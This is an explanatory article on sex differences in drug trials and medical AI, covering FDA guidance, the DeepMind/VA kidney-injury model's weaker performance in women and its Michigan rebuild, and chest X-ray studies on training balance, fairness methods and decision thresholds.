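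FDA kept the other draft, which covers both drugs and devices, but revised it. *FDA revises guidance on studying sex differences, removing gender references* (Eglovitch, 2026) describes the version that FDA released in January 2026 without a formal announcement. The revised draft still advises on recruiting women and designing trials that can weigh benefits and risks in each sex. FDA removed the passages on gender and intersex traits and some technical text on data standards. Once final, the guidance will replace the 1993 guideline, but it too appears to still be a draft, so the agency's standing advice on sex differences in drug trials is 33 years old.

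### Did binding rules work better than advice?

Companies obeyed FDA's regulation no more often than they followed its recommendation. In 2001, according to GAO, 67% of applications presented both safety and effectiveness results by sex, as the regulation required, while 72% contained some analysis comparing women and men on both, which FDA had only recommended. The regulation made little visible difference because nobody at FDA checked whether companies complied.

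The recommendation may have had a considerable effect. Between FDA's 1992 check and GAO's 2001 report, the share of applications with a safety analysis by sex rose from 54% to 81%, and the share with an effectiveness analysis by sex rose from 43% to 89%. The comparison is rough, because GAO accepted a one-line statement as an analysis and looked only at drugs that had succeeded or nearly succeeded. The 1998 regulation may also have contributed to the increase. Still, companies want a smooth review, which gives them a reason to follow advice from the agency that will judge their application.

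Refusing an application or halting a trial is a heavy penalty for a missing table, which may be why FDA was reluctant to do either. A delay also keeps a possibly useful drug from patients, half of them women. GAO recommended the more modest step of having FDA use a standard worksheet to record how many women took part and a review template that requires medical officers to discuss sex differences. The agency was already testing both. These checks take little work, and with them FDA would have found the dozen deficient applications while it could still ask the companies for the missing results.

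Publication gives outsiders the information to criticise a trial, but only after approval, when the company has finished recruiting patients. Diversity action plans would apply before recruitment starts, but they cover only who enrols. A company could meet its enrolment goal for women and never compare their results with men's.

### The gaps that remain

Some researchers and officials now think that women are no longer underrepresented in clinical trials overall. Women make up about half of participants in the trials behind new drugs, and these researchers and officials see the remaining problems as confined to particular diseases, early trials and pregnancy. In its 2026 draft, FDA similarly acknowledges progress in recent decades but says that women remain underrepresented in certain areas of medicine. The evidence mostly supports this view, but the exceptions are large.

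To compare diseases, researchers use the participation-to-prevalence ratio:

$$\text{PPR} = \frac{\text{women's share of trial participants}}{\text{women's share of patients with the disease}}$$

A ratio of 1 means that women enrolled in proportion to their share of patients, and researchers usually treat 0.8 to 1.2 as close enough. Pamela Scott of the FDA and her colleagues calculated it in 2018 for 36 cardiovascular drugs that the agency had approved between 2005 and 2015:

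| Condition | Participation-to-prevalence ratio |
|---|---|
| Pulmonary arterial hypertension | 1.4 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 0.8–1.1 |
| High blood pressure | 0.9 |
| Coronary artery disease | 0.6 |
| Heart attack and unstable angina | 0.6 |
| Heart failure | 0.5–0.6 |

Women made up an average of 46% of participants across these drugs, but in heart failure trials their share of participants was little more than half their share of patients. In GAO's 1992 figures for heart and blood-vessel drugs, women were 32% of participants and about 50% of patients, which gives a rough baseline ratio of 0.64. Twenty years of guidelines and regulations seem to have made little difference to women's representation in trials for coronary disease and heart failure.

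The ratio is limited as a target because it doesn't measure how many women are in a trial. If women are 20% of the patients with a disease, a trial of 500 people can have a perfect ratio with only 100 women, too few to show much about side effects. A trial of 10,000 people with a ratio of 0.6 may still include thousands of women, enough for a useful estimate if someone calculates it.

The gap in early trials is numerically smaller, but it can affect every later patient because these trials determine which doses a company tests. Neither FDA's power to halt trials nor the 2022 law covers healthy women in phase 1. The 1998 rule does require companies to count them, so FDA could publish women's share of phase 1 participants alongside the Snapshots without new legislation.

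Pregnant women have the least protection. FDA excluded them from the 2000 rule, so a company can bar them even from a trial for a life-threatening disease. One commenter objected that pregnant women have the same right as other women to decide about their own treatment. FDA did not dispute their ability to consent but said that their changing physiology complicates research. Those changes can also alter the dose a pregnant patient needs, which is a reason to include pregnant women in trials.

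## A kidney-injury model trained on veterans

The rules on drug and device trials apply to studies that recruit people, but developers of clinical AI often use a health system's existing records instead of recruiting anyone. The training population is then whoever that system has treated. DeepMind, Google's AI company, trained a well-known model for predicting sudden kidney failure on the records of US veterans, 94% of them men.

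In acute kidney injury, the kidneys stop working properly within hours or days. The condition affects up to one in five hospital patients in Britain and the United States, and experts think early treatment could prevent up to 30% of cases, according to *Using AI to give doctors a 48-hour head start on life-threatening illness* (Suleyman and King, 2019). Doctors usually detect it from a rise in creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood. By the time creatinine rises, some of the damage is often hard to reverse, so a warning a day or two earlier could be valuable.

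### What DeepMind reported in 2019

DeepMind developed the model with the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a national network of hospitals, using the records of 703,782 patients. The records contained more than 600,000 health indicators, according to Scientific American. Every six hours during a hospital stay, the model estimated the patient's risk of kidney injury in the next 48 hours. It predicted 55.8% of all episodes and 90.2% of those that later required dialysis, with two false alerts for every correct one.

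Women made up 6.38% of the patients, or about 45,000 people. DeepMind reported in its paper that the model performed less well for them but did not say by how much. A spokeswoman told a reporter that the model detected 44.8% of episodes early in women and 56.0% in men, and that it would need more representative data before wider use. The reporter's article is still available as ThirdEye Data's *deepmind predictive healthcare ai breakthrough for acute kidney injury detection*. Suleyman and King did not mention the gap in their announcement.

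The model caught 55.8% of episodes overall, almost the same as the 56.0% it caught in men, which implies that women had only about 2% of the episodes. If the model had missed every episode in women, it would still have caught about 55% overall.

### Rebuilding the model in Michigan

DeepMind had not made the model public, so outsiders could not run it on other patients. Jie Cao and colleagues at the University of Michigan rebuilt a version of it and published the results in 2022. The full study is a chapter of Cao (2024), *Development and Validation of Transportable, Clinically Applicable and Scalable Machine Learning Models*.

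DeepMind's main model was a neural network, but the VA's research computers lacked the graphics processors needed to train one efficiently, so the Michigan team approximated a second DeepMind model made of gradient-boosted decision trees. This kind of model adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The Michigan version used 1,467 inputs, including sex, laboratory results, vital signs and drugs, compared with 3,599 in DeepMind's. It also lacked the billing codes that had helped DeepMind's model.

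The researchers used records of 278,813 veterans who entered hospital between October 2016 and September 2017, 5.7% of them women. They trained the model on 64% of these patients, used 16% to decide when to stop training and kept 20% for testing. They then tested it on patients from the University of Michigan, where women accounted for half of 165,359 hospitalisations between 2016 and 2020.

The model predicted how severe an injury would become. In stage 1, creatinine rises by at least 0.3 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) or to 1.5 times the patient's usual level. It at least doubles in stage 2. In stage 3 it more than triples or reaches 4.0 mg/dL, and the most severe cases need dialysis. For each level, the researchers calculated the AUC, expressed as a percentage, among patients who had not yet reached it:

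| AUC of the original model | Women veterans | Men veterans | Women at Michigan | Men at Michigan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 79.4% | 81.9% | 84.8% | 84.4% |
| Stage 2 or worse | 76.4% | 77.5% | 65.0% | 66.2% |
| Stage 3 or worse | 71.1% | 83.9% | 76.3% | 82.7% |
| Injury needing dialysis | 89.3% | 95.4% | 95.6% | 95.5% |

The gap was largest for stage 3 injury or worse, at 12.8 points among veterans and 6.4 at Michigan. The Michigan estimate is far more reliable because it is based on about 700 hospitalisations of women with severe injury.

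Press reports described a broader failure. Fierce Biotech's *'Troubling' study finds Google's kidney disease-predicting AI performs worse in women* reported that the model did worse in women "across all levels" of severity, and Fischer (2022) made the same claim in *Google's kidney damage AI yields inferior results in women*. At Michigan, however, the model ranked women's and men's risks equally well for any injury and for injury needing dialysis. Among veterans, its AUC, a measure of how well it ranks patients by risk, was lower for women at every level, but by only about one point for stage 2 or worse. Fischer also wrote that the model was "accurate in 84% of men", mistaking the AUC for the share of patients whose outcome the model predicts correctly.

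Both articles also treated the rebuilt model as Google's own. The rebuilt model's AUC for any injury among veterans was 82.0%, compared with 88.9% for DeepMind's tree model and 92.1% for its neural network. Alan Karthikesalingam, a Google researcher, objected that the Michigan team had assessed the weaker of the two designs. His objection is a good reason not to apply the stage 3 figures to the neural network, but the neural network also caught a smaller share of women's episodes than men's in 2019.

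### Risks that were too high for women

The model's calibration was also worse in women. Cao and colleagues sorted predictions into ten groups by size and measured how far the average prediction in each group was from the observed rate. For any injury among veterans, the average error was 0.43 percentage points in women and 0.21 in men. A new injury followed 2.0% of predictions for women and 3.6% for men, so the error was about a fifth of women's actual risk and 6% of men's. Some of the difference is probably noise, because each group contained far fewer women.

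At Michigan, the errors for any injury were closer between the sexes, at 0.67 points in women and 0.64 in men. The model generally overestimated risk there, more so in women, so a hospital using it would have received too many warnings, especially about women.

Overestimating women's risk would push more women over the alert threshold, so the model would catch more of their episodes. This conflicts with Cao's suggestion that the poor calibration in women could fit DeepMind's finding that its model missed more of their episodes.

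A more likely explanation is that women veterans have kidney injuries less often, so their scores are lower and fewer of their true cases pass a shared threshold. DeepMind's results by race fit this pattern. Its model caught 60.4% of episodes in Black patients and 54.1% in everyone else, although Black patients were only 18.9% of the data. In the Michigan team's VA test data, new injuries were slightly more common in Black patients than in white patients, but the rebuilt model's AUC was slightly lower for Black patients (81.1% against 82.2%). But lower average risk does not explain the gap at stage 3, where the AUC itself was lower in women.

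### Ten more trees

The researchers next tried to repair the model. They kept its 160 trees and added new ones trained on about 33,000 Michigan hospitalisations, half of them women's. They stopped after only 10 new trees, when adding more no longer improved predictions on a separate set of Michigan patients. They then tested the 170-tree model on both test populations.

| AUC for stage 3 or worse (95% confidence interval) | Original, 160 trees | Extended, 170 trees |
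|---|---|---|
| Women at Michigan | 76.3% (75.2–77.4) | 85.5% (84.6–86.5) |
| Men at Michigan | 82.7% (82.0–83.5) | 88.6% (87.9–89.3) |
| Women veterans | 71.1% (65.2–77.0) | 69.1% (63.2–75.0) |
| Men veterans | 83.9% (83.0–84.9) | 82.8% (81.8–83.8) |

At Michigan, the model's performance improved for both sexes, and the gap between them narrowed from 6.4 points to 3.0. Among veterans, performance fell slightly for both sexes, and the gap widened from 12.8 points to 13.8.

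Most of the Michigan improvement seems to have come from fitting the model to Michigan's patients and records, rather than from the larger share of women in the new data. Men gained almost six points, although they were already well represented in the original data. For stage 2 or worse, the extra trees raised the AUC by about 16 points in both sexes and left the small gap between them almost unchanged. Training another ten trees on a Michigan sample that was 94% male could have shown how much including women helped, but the researchers did not report such a comparison.

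Retraining also had drawbacks. At Michigan, the AUC for injury needing dialysis fell from 95.6% to 93.5%. Calibration for any injury improved in women, whose average error dropped below men's. For stage 3 injury or worse, the average error halved in men but barely changed in women, leaving women's error nearly three times as high (0.14 points against 0.05), although the gap in AUC had narrowed.

### Did doctors treat women veterans differently?

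Cao and colleagues reasoned that if the model did badly in women because its training data included too few of them, training on a balanced population should have closed the gap everywhere. The gap did not close among veterans, so they looked for another cause, either in the women themselves or in their care.

To test the first possibility, the researchers built a sample of Michigan women with the same average age as the women veterans and the same proportions of white patients, chronic kidney disease and heart failure. They did this by repeatedly drawing women from the Michigan test set, favouring some over others. Before matching, the Michigan women were on average three years younger than the veterans, more often white (81% against 59%) and more often recorded as having heart failure (23% against 6.5%). If those characteristics explained the poor result among veterans, the model should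 also have done badly in the matched sample. Its AUC there was 85.6%, almost identical to the figure for all Michigan women and far above the 69.1% for women veterans.

The researchers concluded that differences in care were the more likely explanation. This is plausible because the model learns from what doctors do as well as from the patient's condition. A kidney injury enters the records only if someone measures creatinine. If doctors test women less often, the model has less information about them, and some of their injuries are recorded late or never. The same drug or test might also reflect a different level of concern by the doctor when the patient is a woman than when the patient is a man.

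However, the study did not measure any such difference in care, and its tables contain only a faint hint of one. The researchers counted six-hour periods until a patient's last creatinine test, discharge or death, for up to a week. Women veterans averaged 13.7 periods and men 15.2, while at Michigan the averages were 18.0 for women and 18.7 for men. Shorter stays could produce the same pattern. Fierce Biotech nonetheless presented the study as a sign that women veterans may receive "significantly different treatment".

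The evidence that the gap among veterans persisted is also weaker than it looks. Only 94 women in the VA cohort reached stage 3. A fifth of the cohort was in the test set, so the AUC of 71.1% depends on about 19 such women.

The published confidence interval, 65.2% to 77.0%, is probably too narrow. The calculation treated every six-hour prediction as independent, but the 88 predictions that preceded severe injury in these women averaged four or five per woman. If one woman's predictions all carry the same information, the interval would be roughly twice as wide, about 58% to 84%, and its upper end would almost reach the men's AUC of 83.9%. A real gap among women veterans is still likely, particularly since the original model also did worse in Michigan women, but nobody knows whether it is closer to 3 points or 20.

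The change after retraining is smaller still, with the women's AUC falling from 71.1% to 69.1%, well within either interval. Both models ran on the same women, so a paired comparison could detect a smaller change than the separate intervals suggest, but the researchers did not report one. With 19 women, moving just one from the 70th percentile of risk to about the 31st would lower the AUC by two points. The data cannot show that retraining made the gap worse, and Cao acknowledges that the low number of cases may have distorted the result.

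The retraining also did not rule out a shortage of women in the data. It added about 240 hospitalisations of women with severe injury, four times the 60 or so women veterans with severe injury in the original training set, but all of the new patients were from Michigan. If kidney injury in women veterans has different warning signs, the model needed more women veterans in its training data. Sex was among the model's inputs, so it could have learned a separate pattern for them, but 60 cases are very few to learn one from.

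The matching also has limits. It covered four characteristics and matched averages rather than individual patients. The matched Michigan women, for example, varied more in age than the women veterans. The researchers identified earlier illnesses from diagnoses in the year before admission for veterans, but from diagnoses during the current stay at Michigan, so women with "heart failure" in the two data sets may not be comparable. The matched women also came from the hospital whose data had just been used to update the model, which gave them an advantage over any veteran.

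That advantage cannot easily explain the whole difference, though. The updated model also performed better for men at Michigan than for male veterans, but by less than six points, compared with more than 16 for women. Some factor specific to women veterans, or chance among the 19 women in the test set, must account for the rest.

The definition of severe injury could be part of the answer. If a patient's creatinine is normally 0.8 mg/dL, it must more than triple, to over 2.4, to reach stage 3. If a patient with chronic kidney disease has a usual level of 3.5, it only needs to reach 4.0, which is much easier to predict. Women tend to have lower creatinine than men because they have less muscle, so fewer of their severe injuries may be predictable in this way. This might help explain a gap between women and men, but probably not the gap between women at the two sites, since the matched Michigan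 women had the same rate of advanced chronic kidney disease as the veterans.

More VA data would answer several of these questions. The Michigan team used one year of admissions. Ten years at the same rate would include about 940 women with severe injury, enough to shrink the confidence interval to about a third of its current width. Researchers could then retrain the model on women veterans alone and compare how often VA doctors order creatinine tests for equally ill women and men. If the gap closed with more women veterans in the data, the original problem was too little data. If the gap remained and women had fewer tests, the evidence for differences in care would be much stronger.

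### Updating a model where doctors will use it

Whatever caused the gap among veterans, the Michigan results are good evidence for updating a model with local data before using it. In the University of Michigan's *An AI model predicting acute kidney injury works*, Cao described updating as a workaround for hospitals that lack the time, money or expertise to build their own model. Updating keeps what the model learned from a large population and corrects it for a new one.

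Hospitals differ enough to make this worthwhile even within one system. Across VA hospitals, the original model's AUC for any injury ranged from 61.5% to 98.5%, although some of that range was probably due to chance at the smaller hospitals. In *Cross-site transportability of an explainable artificial intelligence model*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) tested a kidney-injury model across six health systems. They found that performance is likely to fall when a model moves between sites, and attributed this to differences in patients' risk factors.

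Training a model on local patients does not guarantee good results. Mass General Brigham's *AI tool moderately successful at predicting hospitalization related kidney injury* describes a test of a commercial model from Epic, which supplies medical record systems. The model performed worse than in Epic's internal tests, even though the hospital group had trained it on its own patients.

An update also improves the model only for the place that supplied the data. Michigan's extended model was slightly worse than the original among veterans at every level of severity, so the VA would have gained nothing if Michigan had sent it back as a fairer model.

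Smaller hospitals may have too few severe cases to update a model or check it by sex. Michigan's update drew on about 240 hospitalisations of women with stage 3 injury. A hospital with a tenth as many patients would have about 24. In a later chapter on kidney injury after heart surgery, Cao found that models trained at single hospitals did worse than models trained across many. A method that let hospitals train a model together without sharing patients' records did about as well as pooling the records. Joint training would give a small hospital a better starting model, but the hospital would still need to check how well it works in its own female patients, which might take years of collecting results.

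### What became of the model

DeepMind and the VA had planned to bring the model into hospitals. Dominic King, DeepMind Health's clinical lead, told Fortune (2019) that the company was talking to regulators, including the FDA, about the approvals it would need. The VA announced that its Palo Alto health system would explore clinical use and work towards a trial. Suleyman and King wrote that the team intended to add predictions to Streams, a phone app that did not use AI but already alerted doctors at a London hospital trust to kidney injury.

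Fischer reported that by December 2022 the status of the Palo Alto trial was unclear. The VA said it was still studying "various approaches" before deciding whether any of the models was suitable. Google had published open-source code and instructions for using the better-performing design, and was offering healthcare providers a version for pilot studies. In 2024, Cao described the model as still not in use at the VA. Doctors do not appear to have relied on its predictions, so there is no evidence that the gap harmed women veterans.

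The Fuller Project, a news organisation that reports on women, says more than 800,000 women use VA services, up from 159,810 in 2001, and that women make up 30% of new patients. A model trained on records that are 6% female would therefore now be used on a different mix of patients, even within the VA. This growth also gives the VA many more women's records for testing and retraining such a model.

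Newer kidney-injury models perform much better than earlier ones at hospitals whose data they weren't trained on. *Deep learning models for acute kidney injury prediction*, published in May 2026, covers 157,323 admissions in three data sets, two of them used only for external validation. On those two, neural networks reached AUCs of about 0.96, while simpler methods, including boosted trees, reached only 0.63 to 0.69. This gives some support to Google's complaint that the Michigan team had tested the weaker design.

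The same study shows why a hospital shouldn't choose a model on AUC alone. One network with an AUC of 0.961 required doctors to evaluate between 18 and 564 patients for each true case, while another with a lower AUC of 0.924 required about two. The abstract reports these results by model and by how far ahead the model predicts, but not by sex.

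## Chest X-ray models trained with too few women

When the Michigan researchers retrained the veterans' kidney model, they changed both the hospital and the share of women, so they could not tell which change had helped. Chest X-rays allow a cleaner experiment because several hospitals have released large collections of images along with each patient's sex. A researcher can draw training sets of equal size from them, vary only the share of women, and measure how well each model works for women and men.

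### Changing only the share of women

Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020), in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, trained a neural network on images from ChestX-ray14, a set of 112,120 chest X-rays from NIH's research hospital. Software had labeled each image with whichever of 14 conditions the radiologist's report mentioned. Each training set contained 48,568 images, with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of them from women. The researchers used the same number of women's and men's images for each disease, so different disease rates could not explain the results. They repeated the experiment with 20 random selections of images and calculated the AUC for each sex.

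Models trained only on men performed worse on women than models trained only on women, and the reverse was true for men. The pattern also appeared with two other network designs and in CheXpert, a larger data set from Stanford's hospital. Even when one sex supplied 25% of the training images, the average AUC for that sex across all the diseases was significantly lower than with a balanced set.

The balanced training set did not detectably worsen the model's performance for either sex. Trained on some 24,000 images of each sex, the model did about as well on men as when trained on 48,000 images of men, and about as well on women as when trained on 48,000 images of women. The experiment replaced men's images with women's to keep the total constant, but a developer can add women's images to an existing set without removing any of the men's.

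The 20 selections came from the same pool of patients, so the study's very small p-values show only that the effect was consistent in these data, not that it was large or would be the same elsewhere.

Newer studies mostly support the result. *Multi Anatomy X-Ray Foundation Model* (2025) trained disease classifiers on CheXpert images of men, women or both, and training on both usually worked best. *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification* (2026) attributes sex gaps in classifying skin lesions mainly to unbalanced training data, although gaps between age groups remained after balancing. However, *The Interplay of Demographic Composition and Supervision Budgets* (2026) reports that when developers have few images showing the disease, training on one group alone may serve that group better, but this advantage can shrink or reverse as they add more such images. A 50/50 split is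 therefore a sensible default but not always the best mix.

### Why balance does not close every gap

Women supply about 44% of the images in ChestX-ray14 and 41% in CheXpert, well above the 25% share that did harm in the experiment. If a model trained on either full dataset works worse for women, a shortage of women in the data is probably not the main reason.

The gap between women and men remained when Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023) cut off the bottom two-fifths of every image, leaving only the part above the breasts. The models did slightly worse for both sexes. The experiment, reported in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, tested the popular explanation that anatomy caused the gap. Breast tissue casts a shadow over the lower lungs, and *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) notes that it can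 hide or confuse findings for human radiologists too.

Weng and colleagues found stronger evidence against the anatomical explanation by comparing the two data sets. In ChestX-ray14, models detected pneumothorax, a lung collapsed by air in the chest, better in men than in women, even when all the training images were of women. In CheXpert, the models did better in women. Breast tissue should have the same effect in both hospitals. They then trained pneumothorax models on one data set and tested them on the other. Large sex gaps appeared only in tests on ChestX-ray14, regardless of which data set the models were trained on. The gap therefore depended on the test images or their labels, and changing the training mix would not have removed it.

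Weng and colleagues could not identify the cause, but there are several possible explanations. Some patients have far more images than others, up to 184 in ChestX-ray14 and 89 in CheXpert, so a few very sick people can dominate both the training and the test results. To avoid this, the researchers used one image per patient.

The labels are also unreliable. A radiologist may write "no change from previous" about a patient who is still ill, and the software may record this as "no finding", meaning no disease. Weng and colleagues got much better results when they chose an image labelled as diseased for each patient who had one, instead of a random image, and they took this as a sign that many "no finding" labels are wrong. The result is suggestive, but their method also limits the healthy comparison group to people who never had the disease label, who may be easier to tell apart from sick patients.

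*Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2022) checked the labels. A radiologist on the team read 1,200 reports that the labeling software had marked "no finding" in MIMIC-CXR, a data set from a Boston hospital. Only 64.1% described a patient without findings. The error rate differed between age groups but not significantly between women and men. With about 600 reports for each sex, the check could have missed a difference of up to about five percentage points. It also could not detect diseases that the original radiologists had overlooked, because the reviewer saw only the reports.

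Chest X-rays can also show treatment, such as the tube doctors often use to drain a pneumothorax. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) shows that models were more likely to miss a pneumothorax in patients without a drain and to wrongly report one in patients with a drain. If one sex has more untreated cases in a hospital's images, the model will seem worse at recognising the disease in that sex.

### Do the models miss more disease in women?

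In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) examined how often models label sick patients as healthy. Those patients might be left waiting if a hospital used such a model to sort patients by urgency. The researchers trained models on MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, ChestX-ray14 and a combination of all three, with 707,626 images, and used the same decision threshold for every patient.

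The models missed disease more often in women than in men in every dataset except ChestX-ray14, where they missed it more often in men. In MIMIC-CXR, they also missed disease more often in patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and people with Medicaid, the public insurance for those on low incomes. Hispanic women had disease missed more often than white women.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues concluded that the models were selectively labelling underserved patients as healthy, rather than making random errors. Random errors would raise both missed disease and false alarms, but the groups with more missed disease had fewer false alarms. The models had possibly learned this pattern from records in which doctors had already underdiagnosed these patients.

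Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker replied in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* that different disease rates can produce the same pattern. In CheXpert, 7% to 9% of images of women over 40 carry the "no finding" label, compared with 14% to 21% for women under 40, depending on race. A model that picks up signs of youth will lean towards "healthy" when an image is unclear, so it will miss more young patients who are ill and raise fewer false alarms for those who are healthy. This explains the result for young patients well, but it explains the result for women only if the women in the data were younger or healthier than the men.

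The reply also points out that the labels used to test the models can include doctors' missed diagnoses. Suppose 100 women have a disease and doctors missed it in 20. A model that finds the disease in all 100 will be scored as having 20 false alarms, while a model that repeats the doctors' mistakes will get a perfect score. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues tested their models on images with the same kind of labels as the training images, so their results cannot distinguish a biased model from biased labels.

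They had anticipated part of the objection about disease rates, arguing that a group should not face more missed diagnoses just because fewer of its members are ill. That is a reasonable standard for how patients should be treated, but the remedy depends on the cause. Moving the threshold can correct for different disease rates but not for biased labels.

### Mostly a matter of the threshold

The most thorough recent test is *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built 117 chest X-ray classifiers on nine publicly available image models and tested them at hospitals in the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Each classifier used one threshold for all patients, and the analysis accounted for repeated images of the same person. Treating every image as independent underestimates the difference in false alarms expected from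 chance by about half.

| Data set | Classifiers tested | Significant sex gap in AUC | Significant sex gap in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR (Boston) | 117 | 0 | 93 |
| CheXpert (Stanford) | 117 | 0 | 55 |
| VinDr-CXR (Hanoi) | 90 | 0 | 36 |
| PadChest (Alicante) | 54 | 8 | 46 |
| ChestX-ray14 (NIH) | 54 | 0 | 0 |

Although the shared threshold often produced more false alarms in one sex, the classifiers separated sick from healthy patients about equally well in women and men. In seven of the eight exceptions in PadChest, the classifier recognised an enlarged heart better in women. When Lotfinia and colleagues pooled all the hospitals, 28 of the 117 classifiers had a significant sex gap in AUC. Those gaps mostly disappeared within single hospitals, so they probably reflected differences between hospitals.

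The 2021 results showed similar AUCs for women and men, but the sex with more missed disease had fewer false alarms. A badly placed threshold can produce this pattern, so the results do not necessarily mean that the models were worse at recognising disease in women.

In this study, a sex gap in AUC averaged across hospitals typically had to reach about 3.5 points to count as significant, so smaller gaps may exist. ChestX-ray14 supplied only 2,797 test patients, which may be why the study did not reproduce the pneumothorax gap that Weng and colleagues found in that dataset. The training images were fairly close to balanced by sex, so the results do not contradict the finding that severe shortages of women do harm.

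Other recent models do rank patients less accurately among women than among men. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports better performance in men in three public data sets. AuntMinnieEurope's *Fairness-aware training improves pneumonia AI performance across sexes* describes a pneumonia model with an AUC of 0.882 in men and 0.837 in women.

### Rebalancing and training for the worst-off group

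A model learns by adjusting its parameters to reduce its *loss*, a penalty for wrong predictions. Standard training minimises the average loss over all images. If women supply 25% of the images, their images count for a quarter of that average, so the model can lower it most easily by improving predictions for men.

In *rebalancing*, the developer repeats women's images in the training set until they are as numerous as men's. *Reweighting* instead multiplies each image's loss by a weight. If 25% of the images are of women, a weight of 2 for each woman's image and 2/3 for each man's gives each sex half of the total weight. Both methods have the same goal, and neither adds information. Larrazabal and colleagues balanced their training sets with images of additional women, which is better than repeating images of the same women.

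Artificial images might help when real ones are scarce. *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026) describes classifiers trained with computer-generated X-rays. Their typical AUC was higher than with an earlier image generator for all ten sex, race and age groups. This comparison between two generators does not show that artificial images of women can replace real ones.

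A more ambitious approach is to train for whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; L_g(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $L_g$ is the average loss in group $g$. After each batch of images, the training program increases the weight of the group with the higher loss, then adjusts the parameters. If women have the higher loss, their weight keeps increasing until men have the higher loss.

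Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that worst-group training fails in large networks without an extra step. These networks can memorise their training images, so the loss falls to almost zero in every group and there is no worst group left to improve. They still do worse on new images from the rare group, because they learned less about it. In one test, networks had to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities, where blond men were rare. Standard and worst-group training both reached only 41.1% accuracy in the worst group. The researchers then added a strong penalty on large parameter values to prevent memorisation. With this penalty, accuracy in the worst group was 86.7% for worst-group training and 37.8% for standard training. Average accuracy for worst-group training was 93.5%, about two points lower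 than for standard training.

Worst-group training has helped chest X-ray models less. When Zhang and colleagues compared nine methods on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, none did better for the worst-off group than simple rebalancing. In the celebrity test, most blond people in the photographs were women, and worst-group training discouraged the model from relying on this known false clue. If a gap in X-rays comes from bad labels or from images that are harder to read, giving those X-rays more weight will not make them more informative.

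### Equal because everyone does worse

Some methods pursue equality directly. The developer adds a penalty for the difference between groups, so the model now minimises

$$\text{average loss} + \lambda \times \text{difference between groups}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much equality counts. Suppose a model misses disease in 20% of sick women and 10% of sick men. It can remove the difference by finding more disease in women, but also by missing it in 20% of men. Making a model worse is easy, and the penalty rewards both solutions equally. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) calls this "levelling down".

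When Zhang and colleagues increased $\lambda$ in three such methods, the differences in error rates between ethnic groups shrank to zero, but the AUC fell and calibration worsened. No group did better on any measure without doing worse on another. The worst-group objective has the advantage of not rewarding higher error for men, because raising their error from 10% to 20% does not lower the maximum group error. However, it also does not penalize higher error for men until they become the worst-off group.

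A method can also close one gap and widen another. AuntMinnieEurope reports on the effect of combining sex-balanced sampling with adversarial training in the pneumonia model. In adversarial training, a second network learns to predict the patient's sex from the model's internal data, and the model learns to prevent this. The overall AUC held at 0.864, but sensitivity improved more in men than in women, which widened the sensitivity gap.

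Methods that need less computation may work as well as retraining the whole network. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) replaced only a network's last layer with boosted decision trees. This reduced differences between groups at least as well as reweighting or adversarial training, with a fraction of the computation.

### Separate thresholds for women and men

If a model ranks patients equally well in both sexes but produces more false alarms in one, the developer can set a separate threshold for each sex without retraining the model. To equalise sensitivity at 80%, for example, the developer uses images not used for training to find the score that 80% of sick women exceed, then does the same for men. The hospital must know each patient's sex to apply the right threshold.

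As with troponin, a lower threshold for women brings more false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues point out that there may be no pair of thresholds that gives two groups the same rates of both false alarms and missed diagnoses. In that case, to equalise both rates, the developer would have to make some results in the better-served group random, which is levelling down again.

They also object that a hospital would need too many thresholds. The two sexes, five age bands and six racial groups in their study would require 60, many based on very few patients. This is a good argument against a threshold for every combination, but a weak one against having one threshold for women and another for men, since any large hospital has many patients of both sexes.

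Bad labels are a greater danger. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025) deliberately mislabelled mammograms from one group, defined by the make of the scanner. The model still found 89.8% of the positive cases in that group with a threshold chosen using correct labels, but only 51.8% with one chosen using the faulty labels. Relabelling the few thousand images used to set the threshold may prevent much of the harm, and it is much less work than relabelling a whole training set.

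### A fair model at a new hospital

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR with six training methods for four diagnostic tasks, and tested them on five other data sets. On new patients from the Boston hospital, several methods greatly reduced the gaps in how often disease was missed, with little loss of AUC. This is better than what Zhang and colleagues had found, perhaps because Yang's team could choose the best compromises from thousands of models. But for the "no finding" task, models with smaller sex gaps in missed disease tended to have larger sex gaps in calibration.

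A model's overall AUC in Boston was a good guide to its AUC elsewhere, but the size of its gaps in Boston did not reliably predict their size elsewhere. The researchers examined 16 combinations of a diagnostic task and a patient characteristic such as sex or age. In five of them, models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere, and in three others the relationship was weak.

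A model can lose its fairness simply because the move affects one sex more:

$$\text{gap at new hospital} = \text{gap at old hospital} + (\text{change in women} - \text{change in men})$$

One model trained on CheXpert missed disease about equally often in women and men at Stanford. In Boston, the rate of missed disease rose by 3.9 percentage points in women and only 0.8 in men, leaving a gap of about three points. A Boston doctor could not have predicted this gap from the Stanford results. One response is to update the model with data from local patients, as the Michigan researchers did, but the hospital has to measure the gap first.

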